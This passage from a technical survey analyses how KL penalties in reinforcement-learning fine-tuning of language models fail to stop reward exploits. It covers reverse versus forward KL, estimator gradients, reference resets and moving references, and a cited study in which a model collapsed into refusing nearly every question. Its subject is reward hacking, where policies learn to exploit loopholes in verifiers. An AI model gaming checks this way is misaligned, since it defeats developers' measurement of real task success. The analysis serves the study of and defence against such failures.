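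This matters for exploits because they are often easier to produce reliably than honest solutions. Suppose again that honest attempts pass 95% of the time and the exploit always passes. An unrestricted policy could drop the 5% of honest attempts that fail. The rest would earn the same reward as the exploit, and the exploit's odds relative to honest attempts would rise by only about 5%. A real model usually cannot predict which of its attempts will fail. If training can change only how often the model uses the exploit, the exploit keeps its advantage of Δ = 0.05 in average reward, and its odds rise by a factor of exp(0.05/β), which is 3.5 at β = 0.04, 148 at β = 0.01 and about 22,000 at β = 0.005.

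Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, apply the closed form to strategies, which they define as groups of outputs that training updates tend to reinforce or suppress together. They prove that for any target probability below 1, a large enough ratio of reward gap to β makes the optimum put at least that much probability on one strategy. An exploit that starts at a probability of one in a million reaches 99% at a ratio of 18.4. In their experiments, GRPO runs with a KL penalty also collapsed late in training, with a sudden drop in accuracy. The closed form alone does not explain that drop, because the optimum never earns less average reward than the reference policy.

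Researchers disagree about how much the direction of the KL divergence contributes to this loss of variety. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss to reinforcement learning minimizing the reverse KL, which lets a policy neglect parts of the target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues had earlier argued that this common explanation applies mainly to models too limited to match the target. They argue that flexible models lose variety because a small β or an uneven reference already concentrates the target itself. The two accounts are compatible, since a language model may be flexible in some respects and limited in others.

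Replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one changes the target, and for a rare exploit the change is for the worse. The formula that GX-Chen and colleagues derive for the forward penalty is

π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than every reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a rare exploit and β below Δ, this puts the exploit's probability at roughly 1 − β/Δ, almost regardless of how rare it was. With Δ = 0.1 and β = 0.02, the optimal policy exploits 80% of the time, compared with 0.015% under the reverse penalty. As in the coding example, the forward KL barely registers an increase in something the reference almost never did. GX-Chen and colleagues mention that some GRPO implementations may penalize the forward KL unintentionally.

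### What a bound on the divergence guarantees

Developers often monitor the KL divergence itself, or adjust β to hold it near a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. A low reading rules out less than it may seem to. If the reference produces an exploit with probability p0, a policy that uses it with probability q, and otherwise behaves like the reference, has a divergence of

q · ln(q/p0) + (1 − q) · ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p0)]

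When q = 1, the KL divergence is ln(1/p0), so always using a one-in-a-million exploit adds only 13.8 nats. Using it in half of answers adds 6.2 nats, and in a tenth of answers about 1.1. A target of 10 nats would allow it in about three-quarters of answers.

Averaging makes the divergence look even smaller. If the policy always exploits one prompt in a hundred and matches the reference on the rest, the average divergence is 0.14 nats per prompt. Even on an exploited prompt, 13.8 nats over a 1,000-token answer is only about 0.014 nats per token.

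Moya and colleagues derive what the penalty does guarantee, assuming that training follows the exact gradient with a fixed β and 0-or-1 rewards. The objective never falls along such a path. Starting from the reference, where the divergence is zero, the pass rate can rise by at most 1 minus its initial value, and the penalty cannot exceed that gain. Hence

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ (1 − initial pass rate) / β

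For the coding example, with an initial pass rate of 0.51 and β = 0.04, the bound on the KL divergence is about 12 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of exploits differs from its reference value by at most √(KL/2). Once the divergence reaches 2 nats, this limit is at least 1 and rules out nothing. Guaranteeing a change of at most 0.1 would require a divergence of no more than 0.02 nats, which the first bound ensures only if β is at least about 25. At the coefficients developers use, the guarantee therefore places almost no limit on exploitation.

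Both bounds limit the size of the change but not its direction. The same researchers prove that no correction based only on the verifier's feedback can guarantee fewer exploits without losing correct answers. They take a set of accepted answers, some correct and some exploits, and swap the labels. The verifier's rewards, the reference policy and every training update stay the same, so any update that makes exploits rarer under the original labels makes correct answers rarer under the swapped ones. A KL penalty can still work on a particular task if the reference policy happens to favor correct answers there. Guaranteeing this requires information from outside the verifier, which Moya and colleagues get by auditing some of the accepted answers.

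### Rewards with extreme errors

So far, the reward gap Δ has had a fixed size. A learned reward model can make errors of many sizes, and if very large errors are common enough, a policy can gain a great deal of reward with almost no KL divergence. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the error.

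How much exploitation a KL penalty allows depends on how quickly large rewards become rare under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any reward level and any positive KL divergence, some policy has a mean reward above that level and a divergence below that amount. If true quality is light-tailed, so that the extreme rewards come from errors in the reward, that policy's true quality approaches the reference policy's or falls below it.

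The proof constructs such a policy by making rewards above t happen with probability c/t. Since each of them is worth more than t, together they add at least about c to the average. The cost in divergence is roughly

(c/t) · ln[(c/t) / P(U > t)]

Suppose c = 1 and the tail is heavy, with a probability of 1/t³ of exceeding t. At t = 1,000, the policy raises that probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand, with a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the divergence is below 0.00003 nats, and the gain in average reward is at least as large. If the probability instead falls exponentially, as e^(−t), the divergence stays at about 1 nat however large t becomes. With light tails, a limit on divergence therefore also limits the average reward.

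If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true quality grows without bound as the KL penalty coefficient β approaches zero.

To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence, because the sequence was so improbable, and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. Sampling reveals little about the extreme tail, and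 the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so both methods could have missed an exploit that needs less KL divergence.

Light tails alone don't make a reward safe, because the reassuring theorem also requires errors to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the error averages zero at every level of quality. Quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the score is noisy for outputs within one standard deviation of the mean but exact for all others. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so selecting for them brings quality back to the average. The researchers suspect a similar dependence explains why earlier experiments found that true quality fell under heavy optimization, even though the reward models they tested had light tails.

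A 0-or-1 verifier avoids the catastrophic case because its rewards are bounded. But at β = 0.04, a reward gap of one point is still enough for the one-in-a-million exploit to appear in nearly all responses at the optimum.

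## How fast and how strongly the penalty pulls

Many runs end before the policy reaches the optimum, so a penalty's effect also depends on how quickly exploits grow and how strongly the penalty pulls against them. Both are easiest to follow in a model with only two outcomes, the exploit and everything else. The calculations in this section use simplified models of this kind, with exact gradients, no clipping and, except where noted, no division by the spread of the rewards. Their step counts are useful for comparing penalties but would be different in a real run.

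### How an exploit grows under the penalty

Let p be the exploit's current probability and v = ln[p/(1 − p)] its log-odds, which start at the reference value v0. The exploit earns Δ more than the other outcome. As v rises, the penalized objective J changes at the rate

dJ/dv = p(1 − p) · [Δ − β(v − v0)]

The factor p(1 − p) appears because a change in log-odds barely moves a probability that is already close to 0 or 1. Natural-gradient updates remove it. They measure a step by how far the output distribution moves, which means multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, as Zhang and Ba (2026) explain in *EMA Policy Gradient*. With two outcomes, the Fisher information is simply p(1 − p), so what remains is

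dv/dt = Δ − β(v − v0)

and the solution is

v(t) = v0 + (Δ/β) · (1 − e^(−βt))

or v0 + Δt without a penalty. Time t counts training steps with a step size of 1. With a step size of 0.1, everything would take ten times as long.

The table applies this to an exploit that the reference produces once in a million samples and that earns 0.1 more than other outputs.

| β | Steps until 1% of outputs are exploits | Steps until half are | Final level |
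|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 138 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 97 | 149 | practically 100% |
| 0.005 | 124 | 235 | 99.8% |
| 0.0072 | 151 | 728 | 52% |
| 0.01 | 255 | never | 2.2% |

The penalty exerts no pull at the start, when v equals v0, and its pull grows only as the policy moves away from that point. In every run in the table, the exploit's odds therefore rise by about 10% per step at first. After 50 steps without a penalty, the exploit is 148 times as likely as it was at the start. With β = 0.0072, it is still 67 times as likely.

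A penalty slightly too weak to prevent an exploit therefore delays it. At β = 0.0072, the exploit takes 577 steps to go from 1% to half of outputs, compared with 46 steps without a penalty. The reward curve gives little warning, because exploits have added only 0.001 to the average reward when they make up 1% of outputs, and the next 0.049 is spread over hundreds of steps.

The penalty can explain only a limited delay. At a β of about 0.00724, the exploit would never quite reach half of outputs. It reaches half after 353 steps if β is 10% below that value, after 643 steps if β is 1% below, and after 955 steps if β is 0.1% below. For the penalty to delay a single exploit to many times its unpenalized arrival time, β would have to be implausibly close to the threshold.

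A training set can contain many exploits, though, and the penalty spreads out the times at which they become common. With β = 0.005 and Δ still at 0.1, an exploit that starts at one in ten thousand outputs reaches half of outputs after 123 steps, one that starts at one in a million after 235, and one that starts at one in a hundred million after 508. Without the penalty, the same three would take 92, 138 and 184 steps. With the penalty, an exploit that starts at one in a billion would level off at about a third of outputs. A run that looks stable after 300 steps may therefore have picked up only the exploits that were more common at the start.

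### After the loophole closes

Developers sometimes find a loophole during a run and fix the scorer. If the exploit then earns the same as other outputs, Δ becomes 0 and the penalty acts alone:

v(t) − v0 = (v_start − v0) · e^(−βt)

The excess log-odds decay with a time constant of 1/β, which is 25 steps at β = 0.04, 200 at 0.005 and 1,000 at 0.001. Without a penalty, they do not decay.

If a policy at β = 0.005 has reached its final level of 99.8% exploits when the fix is applied, exploits fall below half of outputs after 74 steps and below 1% after 155. Recovery is slower with a weaker penalty. At β = 0.001, exploits take 52 steps to grow from 1% to half of outputs. If the fix is applied at that point, they take about 400 steps to fall back to 1%.

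The exploit is most likely to tie with other outputs on prompts that the policy cannot solve honestly, because after the fix both kinds of attempt fail. Where honest attempts pass, they now earn more than the exploit, so the reward itself makes the exploit less frequent. With a one-point gap, exploits in the first example would drop below half of outputs in about six steps, almost entirely because of the reward. The penalty matters for recovery mainly where no other output earns more than the exploit.

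### Why the pull fades near certainty

Ordinary gradient ascent on v keeps the factor that natural-gradient updates remove:

dv/dt = p(1 − p) · [Δ − β(v − v0)]

The balance point is the same, but the speed now depends on p. The factor is 0.25 when half of outputs are exploits and about 0.002 when 99.8% are. In the first recovery example, going from 99.8% exploits back to half takes about 5,300 steps instead of 74. The penalty still favors the reference, but it has almost no effect on a policy that is already nearly certain.

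The same factor protects against exploits that start out rare. Without any penalty, an exploit that starts at one in a million outputs would take about ten million steps to reach half of outputs under the ordinary gradient, because the policy almost never samples it and there is almost nothing to reinforce. Under the natural gradient, it would take 138 steps. Neither model describes real optimizers, because they work from finite samples, rescale gradients and update parameters that are shared among prompts.

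The fading also appears in an approximation that Zhang and Ba use. For a policy close to its reference, they write the gradient of the KL divergence as F(θ − θ_ref), where θ is the model's parameters and F is the Fisher information matrix. The penalty therefore acts like a spring whose stiffness depends on direction. A choice that the policy makes with near certainty has almost no Fisher information, so the penalty pulls only weakly in that direction.

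Dividing rewards by their standard deviation further strengthens the reward relative to the penalty. If the exploit is the only source of reward differences, the standard deviation in a large group is Δ√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of responses that use the exploit and Δ is the extra reward they earn. The reward's push then becomes √(p(1 − p)), while the penalty's pull keeps the factor p(1 − p). At 99.8% exploits, the first factor is about 0.045 and the second about 0.002, so the reward's push fades much more slowly than the penalty's pull.

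### When a model learns to refuse everything

A shared fading factor can do more than slow a recovery. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a scoring rule meant to discourage language models from making things up. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ, and a refusal scores 0. An ideal policy answers whenever its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 82% for λ = 4.5.

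If v is now the log-odds of answering, the gradient has the same form as before, with the expected score of an answer, m, in place of Δ. When every prompt has its own adjustable v, the policy settles at v0 + m/β. For small enough β, it answers the prompts worth answering and refuses the others, so saturation alone does not lead to the wrong policy.

The collapse into refusal that Che and colleagues prove requires three conditions. Answering everything must lose points on average. Refusal must be a discrete choice that the policy can make with probability near 1. The prompts must also share a bounded readout, in which the same few parameters turn a confidence signal of limited range into the decision to answer. Prompts where answering loses points then lower the probability of answering prompts where it would earn them. By the time the policy refuses nearly everything, the reward gradient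 that could separate the two kinds of prompt has faded, and so has the penalty's pull toward the reference policy, which did answer.

Under some further conditions, which the researchers checked on their runs, the average reward rises toward zero, with the remaining gap shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/t. On a reward curve this looks like improvement followed by a plateau. The policy can eventually escape the plateau by becoming more selective about which prompts to answer, but the time this takes grows exponentially with how far the readout has to adjust. The penalty hardly changes the timing. In a simulation, average reward became positive after about 11,800 units of time at β = 0.0001 and 8,700 at β = 0.01. Refusing everything also produces only a modest KL divergence. If the reference answers 88% of the time on every prompt, the divergence is ln(1/0.12), or 2.1 nats.

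Che and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on trivia questions. The model got 15–35% of samples right on four-fifths of the questions and at least 90% on the rest. Its first token had to be a marker for either answering or refusing. On 500 easier held-out questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten steps in all three random seeds. By step 8,000 it was below 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was right about 94–97% of the time throughout training, so it had not lost the knowledge.

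A control run kept the KL penalty on all questions but removed the reward signal from the hard ones. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient on a fixed test batch was zero, compared with 108 in the control. The penalty's gradient on the decision to answer was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the collapsed runs.

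In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter version, the median stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then recovered to 1.0 before step 8,000, although the mean reached only 0.65. Evidently, a plateau can end after thousands of steps without a change to the objective.

The researchers chose the question mix to meet the first condition and forced the model to choose between two options at the first token, so the result may not carry over to refusals in free text. Refusal was also not an exploit, because the score was exactly what they wanted to maximize. The mechanism could still apply to exploits. An exploit that raises reward on most prompts could, through shared parameters, become nearly certain even on prompts where it doesn't, and the penalty would then do little to bring back the alternatives.

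Group normalization also makes this scoring rule worse. When a group of G samples contains one answer and the rest are refusals, the answer's advantage is √(G − 1) if it is correct and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever λ is. In these groups, a penalty of 4.5 acts like a penalty of 1, so the threshold for answering drops from 82% to 50%.

A forward KL penalty would escape the fading. Its derivative with respect to v is

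d/dv KL(π_ref ‖ π) = p − p0

with no factor that vanishes near certainty. If the reference usually answers and the policy always refuses, p − p0 is close to −1, and the penalty pushes the probability of answering back up with a force of about β. Che and colleagues show that this holds the answer rate at a level proportional to β. Under the reverse KL, the corresponding floor is exponentially small, around 10⁻¹³ at β = 0.01 in their example. The forward KL also pulls at nearly full strength against an exploit that has become almost certain. Against a rare exploit it is much weaker, which matters for the GRPO implementations that apply it unintentionally.

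### Estimating the divergence from samples

Training code cannot sum over all possible outputs, so it estimates the KL divergence from the outputs it has sampled. Three estimators are in common use. With L = log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] for a sampled output, they are

k1 = L

k2 = L²/2

k3 = e^(−L) − 1 + L

The table gives their values for the earlier checkpoint in the coding example. That checkpoint produces the sound solution with probability 0.60, the failed attempt with probability 0.10 and the exploit with probability 0.30.

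| | Sound solution | Failed attempt | Exploit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.18 | −1.59 | 3.40 | 0.97 |
| k2 | 0.02 | 1.26 | 5.78 | 1.87 |
| k3 | 0.02 | 2.31 | 2.43 | 0.97 |

The true divergence is 0.97 nats. On average, k1 and k3 match it, while k2 is off by almost a factor of two. Many implementations use k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less than k1 from sample to sample. It is a good choice for monitoring divergence.

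Training uses the gradient of the penalty, and a correct estimate of KL divergence can have the wrong gradient. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows how this happens. When code adds an estimator to the loss, automatic differentiation treats the sampled outputs as fixed. It therefore misses the part of the true gradient that comes from how the parameters affect which outputs the policy samples.

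With k1 in the loss, the derivative is ∇log π(y|x), which averages to zero over the policy's own samples because probabilities always sum to 1. The k1 term therefore adds noise to each update but no consistent pull toward the reference. The derivative of k2 is L · ∇log π(y|x), whose average is exactly the gradient of the reverse KL, even though the average of k2 itself differs from the reverse KL. For k3, the average derivative is the gradient of the forward KL. In the coding example, the downward pull on the exploit's logit (the raw score from which the model computes its probability) is 0 with k1 in the loss, 0.73 with k2 and 0.29 with k3, before multiplying by β.

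If the KL estimate is part of the reward, it acts as a fixed number that multiplies ∇log π(y|x). Then k1 gives the reverse KL gradient, as in the early systems, while k3 gives the reverse KL gradient minus the forward one. For the one-in-a-million exploit, this difference changes sign once the exploit's probability exceeds about 94%, and the penalty then pushes the policy further toward the exploit.

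Tang and Munos, like Che and colleagues, use the names of the two KL directions the other way round, so readers comparing papers need to check the formulas.

### What the placement does in training

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics using RLOO with β from 0.05 to 1. The gradients in the table are averages over a single choice, with samples from the current policy.

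| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable, best scores |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some values of β |
| k2 in the loss | Reverse KL | Outside the study |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss (GRPO) | Forward KL | Stable, lower scores |

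With k1 in the loss, the stable runs performed about as well as runs without a penalty, which is consistent with the penalty's gradient averaging zero. The researchers think the added noise may explain the unstable runs. Tang and Munos saw a similar effect in a small simulation, where minimizing k1 as a loss made the divergence drift upward.

Of the two stable options, k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on university-level science questions, which were outside the training domain. For Llama, the larger gain was on mathematics. Shah and colleagues also tried using each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient for either one. These runs also beat k3 in the loss, which makes it more likely that the gradient explains the difference, rather than some other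 property of k1.

They also trained models on outputs from policies that were 5, 10 or 20 updates old, as large asynchronous systems do. In those runs, the two stable options prevented instabilities that appeared without a penalty. When training used fresh samples, smaller values of β gave better scores, and the best run on a code-reasoning task had no penalty. All of these experiments used answer checks that the researchers treat as reliable, so the results show stability and accuracy but not how well each option keeps a model from exploiting a flawed check.

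### The same β under the two divergences

For a single choice with two outcomes, the balance of forces shows how much the estimator can matter. With k3 in the loss, the policy settles where the reward's push equals the forward KL's pull:

p(1 − p)Δ = β(p − p0)

With Δ = 0.1, β = 0.02 and p0 of one in a million, the closed-form formulas give an optimal exploit probability of 80% under the forward KL penalty and 0.015% under an exact reverse KL penalty. These optima differ so much because the two penalties pull with different force. When the exploit's probability is 0.1%, the reward pushes it up with a force of 0.0001. The reverse KL penalty pulls it down with a larger force, 0.00014, because its pull is multiplied by the exploit's gain in log-odds. The forward KL penalty pulls it down with a force of only 0.00002.

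Individual samples show the same difference. In the loss, k3 multiplies the gradient of a sampled output by 1 − π_ref/π. This factor is 0.9 for an exploit that has become ten times as likely as under the reference, and almost exactly 1 for one that has become a million times as likely. With k2, the factors are 2.3 and 13.8.

| β | Exploits under the reverse KL | Exploits with k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
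| 0.005 | 99.8% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 2.2% | 90% |
| 0.02 | 0.015% | 80% |
| 0.04 | 0.0012% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.0003% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |

With k3 in the loss, which acts as a forward KL penalty, the exploit becomes rare only when β is about as large as the reward gap, however improbable the exploit was at first. The reverse KL penalizes the exploit more if it was initially less probable, so a β of about 1/14 of the reward gap is enough to keep the exploit's probability below half. At very small β, the forward KL limits the exploit more than the reverse KL does, because it always keeps some probability on the other outputs.

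Dividing by the spread of rewards weakens both k3 in the loss and the reverse KL penalty. If the exploit is again the only source of reward differences and groups are large, a policy trained with k3 in the loss and β = 0.02 settles at 99.96% exploits. With the reverse KL, the policy settles below 100% only if β is at least about 0.14.

When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, the two gradients reached similar rewards at a given divergence. Tang and Munos attribute this to the policy staying close to its reference, where the two divergences are nearly equal. In a second experiment, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing only the KL divergence, which was large at the start. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while using k3 in the loss made little progress.

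The first result is only limited evidence against exploits, because the average divergence can be low even when one is present. An exploit whose probability has risen from one in a million to one in a thousand adds only about 0.006 nats to the divergence, yet the reverse KL already pulls on it seven times as hard as the forward KL.

### Charging a token for what comes after it

Code usually computes the penalty token by token. When the penalty is part of the loss, each token is penalized only for its own departure from the reference. The gradient of the divergence over whole answers would also penalize an early token for the later departures it leads to. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive this missing term in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. Tang and Munos point out that a token-level loss recovers only part of the full gradient, even when every token's own gradient is correct.

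The missing term can matter a great deal for an exploit that takes several tokens to write. Suppose the exploit requires six tokens in a row, each with a probability of 10% under the reference, so the full sequence again has a probability of one in a million. With Δ = 0.1 and β = 0.02, a penalty on whole answers still holds the exploit at 0.015%. If the penalty for each token counts only that token's departure from the reference, an exact reverse KL penalty lets the exploit reach about 29%. At the last token, the policy can gain the full reward with only a modest departure from the reference. This makes the fifth token worth choosing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier token.

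When k3 is applied to each token, the exploit's probability settles at about 3.5%, much lower than the 80% for a single choice. Each token's probability starts at 10%, and the forward KL pulls hard on a token as its probability approaches 1. Which estimator allows more exploitation therefore depends on whether the exploit requires one improbable token or several moderately unlikely ones.

Putting the penalty in the reward applies it to whole answers, but it interacts badly with group normalization. In Yao and colleagues' experiments with GRPO, all three Qwen3 models collapsed when the KL term was added to the reward before normalization. Shah and colleagues found the same placement stable, but their estimators did not divide by the standard deviation. Normalization is a likely explanation for the difference, since it turns even a negligible penalty into full-size advantages when every answer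 in a group is correct.

Yao and colleagues avoid the problem by normalizing the verifier's rewards first. They then subtract, from each token's advantage, β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the answer. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, their 30-billion-parameter model solved 64% of problems in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 51% when trained with the usual penalty in the loss. The 4-billion-parameter model did better with the usual penalty, 47% to 41%. In their full-model runs, Che and colleagues also separated the reward from the KL term by giving each its own baseline.

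Zhang and Ba disagree that the full gradient is better for reasoning models. They argue that when answers are long and rewards are reliable, penalizing every token for all later departures from the reference model does not help, and that the penalty should act on individual tokens through the loss. One of their estimators corrects the token-level gradient by multiplying k3 by a ratio that always equals 1 but still has a gradient, which restores the part that automatic differentiation misses. Their argument depends on reliable rewards because, if the reward has a loophole, penalizing tokens for later departures is what discourages the model from starting a multi-token exploit.

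## Moving the reference policy or dropping the penalty

A KL penalty normally measures distance from the same frozen model for the whole run. When progress stalls, some developers replace that reference with a newer copy of the policy. Others leave the penalty out from the start.

### Resetting the reference at a plateau

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model at NVIDIA for about 16,000 GPU hours. They observed that the KL term can increasingly dominate the loss during training, so the policy changes less and less. A fixed reference penalizes useful changes along with harmful ones.

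The developers' remedy is a hard reset. They monitor scores on held-out problems, along with the KL divergence, entropy and answer length. When the scores drop sharply or stop improving, they copy a recent version of the policy into the reference, which brings the divergence back to about zero. They also clear the optimizer's state, including its running averages of past gradients, then resume training.

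The full recipe took eight consecutive runs. Extending the first run without a reset caused a sharp drop on programming problems, whereas a reset with the same settings let validation scores rise again. Later runs also changed the data, the number of samples per prompt and the reward. When the model began repeating itself without ending its answers, the researchers added a penalty for answers that did not end properly. These changes make it hard to credit the later gains to the resets, and even the first reset changed both the reference policy and the optimizer state.

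The k3 estimator in the loss may explain how the KL term could dominate even though β was only 0.0001. Suppose training has made a token 10,000 times less likely than it was under the reference. On the rare occasions when the policy samples that token, k3 multiplies its gradient by 1 − 10,000. Even after multiplication by β, the resulting weight is about as large as a typical reward advantage. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, attributes noisy updates and unstable training to such unbounded weights. Resetting the reference removes them because it returns all the probability ratios to about 1.

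### What repeated resets do to the optimum

Call each stretch of training between resets a round. A round that reaches its optimum multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β), up to the normalizing constant. The next round uses the resulting policy as its reference, so it multiplies by the same factor again. After i rounds, the policy is

π_i(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(i · r(x, y)/β)

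Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is the optimum of a single run with the original reference and a coefficient of β/i. The table applies the result, with β = 0.02, to an exploit that initially appears in one in a million outputs and earns 0.1 more reward than the other outputs.

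| Completed rounds | Equivalent β without resets | Exploits at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.015% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.0067 | 77% |
| 4 | 0.005 | 99.8% |

Three resets of the reference policy take the exploit from negligible to nearly universal, even though β stays the same. Each round adds 5 to the exploit's log-odds, and the penalty does not pull the policy back at the start of a round.

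This loosening cannot explain why resets helped in Liu and colleagues' experiments. With β = 0.0001, a reward gap of 0.1 allows the log-odds to rise by 1,000 even before any reset, so the penalty barely constrained the optimum.

The equivalence also requires the reverse KL. With k3 in the loss, β = 0.2 and the same reward gap, each round only doubles a rare exploit's probability. Three rounds raise it from one in a million to eight in a million, whereas it would settle at about 33% in a single run with β = 0.067. With k3, resetting the reference can therefore be much safer than weakening the penalty.

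### Exploits that become part of the reference

An exploit that the policy learns before a reset becomes part of the new reference, so the penalty then discourages the policy from unlearning it. In the coding example, exploits make up 2% of passing outputs at the optimum when the reference is the original model. That share rises to 33% if the developers reset the reference to the earlier checkpoint, and to 67% if they reset it to the later one. As before, β does not affect these shares.

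The new reference also makes a later fix to the scorer less effective. Suppose the developers reset the reference after the fourth round in the table, when 99.8% of outputs are exploits, and then change the scorer so that exploits earn 0.1 less than other outputs. With β = 0.02, the new optimum still contains 77% exploits. With the original reference, it would contain almost none. If exploits instead earn the same as other outputs after the fix, the penalty keeps their share at 99.8%.

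These figures are inferences from the formula. Ackermann and colleagues did not test what happens to an exploit that a policy learned before a reset. By the same reasoning, a reset protects legitimate skills just as well as exploits, so its effect depends on what the policy has learned by then. Validation scores can help developers choose when to reset, but not if the validation problems use a verifier with the same loophole.

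A reset also lowers the logged KL divergence to about zero, which hides how far the policy has moved since training began. Developers can still measure that distance by keeping the original model and continuing to log the divergence from it.

### References that follow the policy

Zhang and Ba replace occasional resets with a reference that moves gradually. Its parameters are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's:

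θ_EMA ← η · θ_EMA + (1 − η) · θ

With η = 0.99, each update moves the reference 1% of the way toward the current policy. The researchers recommend this value with an update every ten training steps. At that rate, the reference takes about 690 steps to close half the distance to a policy that has stopped changing.

Their equations show why a moving reference slows a policy without stopping it. Suppose the reward pushes steadily in one direction. Let α be the learning rate and λ the Fisher information in that direction, which measures how strongly the output distribution responds to a change in the parameters. If the reference moves at every step, the gap between policy and reference grows until the policy's speed settles at this fraction of its speed without a penalty:

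(1 − η) / (1 − η + αβλ)

For η = 0.99 and αβλ = 0.01, the fraction is one half. For a fixed reference, η is 1 and the fraction is zero, so the policy eventually stops moving. Zhang and Ba show that if the penalty is so strong that αβλ exceeds 1 + η in any direction, the gap oscillates with growing swings.

In the two-outcome model from the previous section, with β = 0.02 and a reward gap of 0.1, a fixed reference keeps the one-in-a-million exploit rare. If the reference instead moves 0.1% of the way toward the current policy at each step, roughly the recommended rate, the exploit reaches half of outputs after about 1,950 steps, compared with 138 steps without a penalty. The moving reference therefore delays the exploit but doesn't limit how common it eventually becomes.

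The extra freedom appears useful when the reward reflects real success at the task. In Zhang and Ba's experiments, a moving reference raised average accuracy from 50.3% to 52.8% on six mathematics benchmarks and from 31.2% to 34.8% on questions that required a search engine. Zhang and Ba did not test whether the policies exploited flaws in the reward.

At the extreme, the reference can be the policy that sampled the current batch. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses such a penalty in experiments that train small models from scratch. With β = 0.04, the penalty kept GRPO stable while the optimizer took several steps on the same samples. Without it, error rose during training when the only reward came at the end of a task. But the penalty starts from zero with every batch, so it doesn't restore behavior the policy lost in earlier batches.

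### Resets against a gold reward model

Ackermann and colleagues tested resetting the reference policy on summaries of Reddit posts. They treated a strong open reward model's scores as the true ("gold") reward. They labeled about 278,000 pairs of summaries with this model and trained a proxy reward model on those labels. They usually reset the reference every 200 steps and tuned β separately for runs with and without resets.

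The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary.

| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets added 8 to 16 points for three of the models and nothing for the fourth, which already did very well with a fixed reference. With resets, the smaller Pythia model beat the larger one trained without them.

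For Pythia 1B, resets worked better than lowering β, which suggests that they do more than loosen the penalty. The researchers compared β = 0.3 with resets against a constant β = 0.06, which should have the same optimum after five rounds. Around then, the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. Keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/i in round i beat a constant β but fell short of resets. The researchers attribute the advantage of resets to the new reference keeping the policy near the good region it found in the previous round. Another possibility is that the equivalence did not hold exactly, because the runs put the penalty in the loss, where the common k3 estimator follows the forward KL.

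The changes within each round bear more directly on training past a plateau. Right after a reset, reward rose quickly and the gradient norm, the gradient's overall size, spiked. Once reward had stabilized, the gradient norm fell, and the proxy predicted the gold model's preferences between pairs of the policy's own summaries more accurately. Longer rounds, which leave more time after the reward has leveled off, also gave better results, although they required more computation.

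This is evidence that continued training on a flat reward can improve a policy. However, the error measure compares summaries with one another, so if the policy uses the same exploit in every summary, the effect cancels and the error can fall. The higher gold scores make this an unlikely explanation for the overall result, but they would not reveal an exploit that raises the scores from both reward models.

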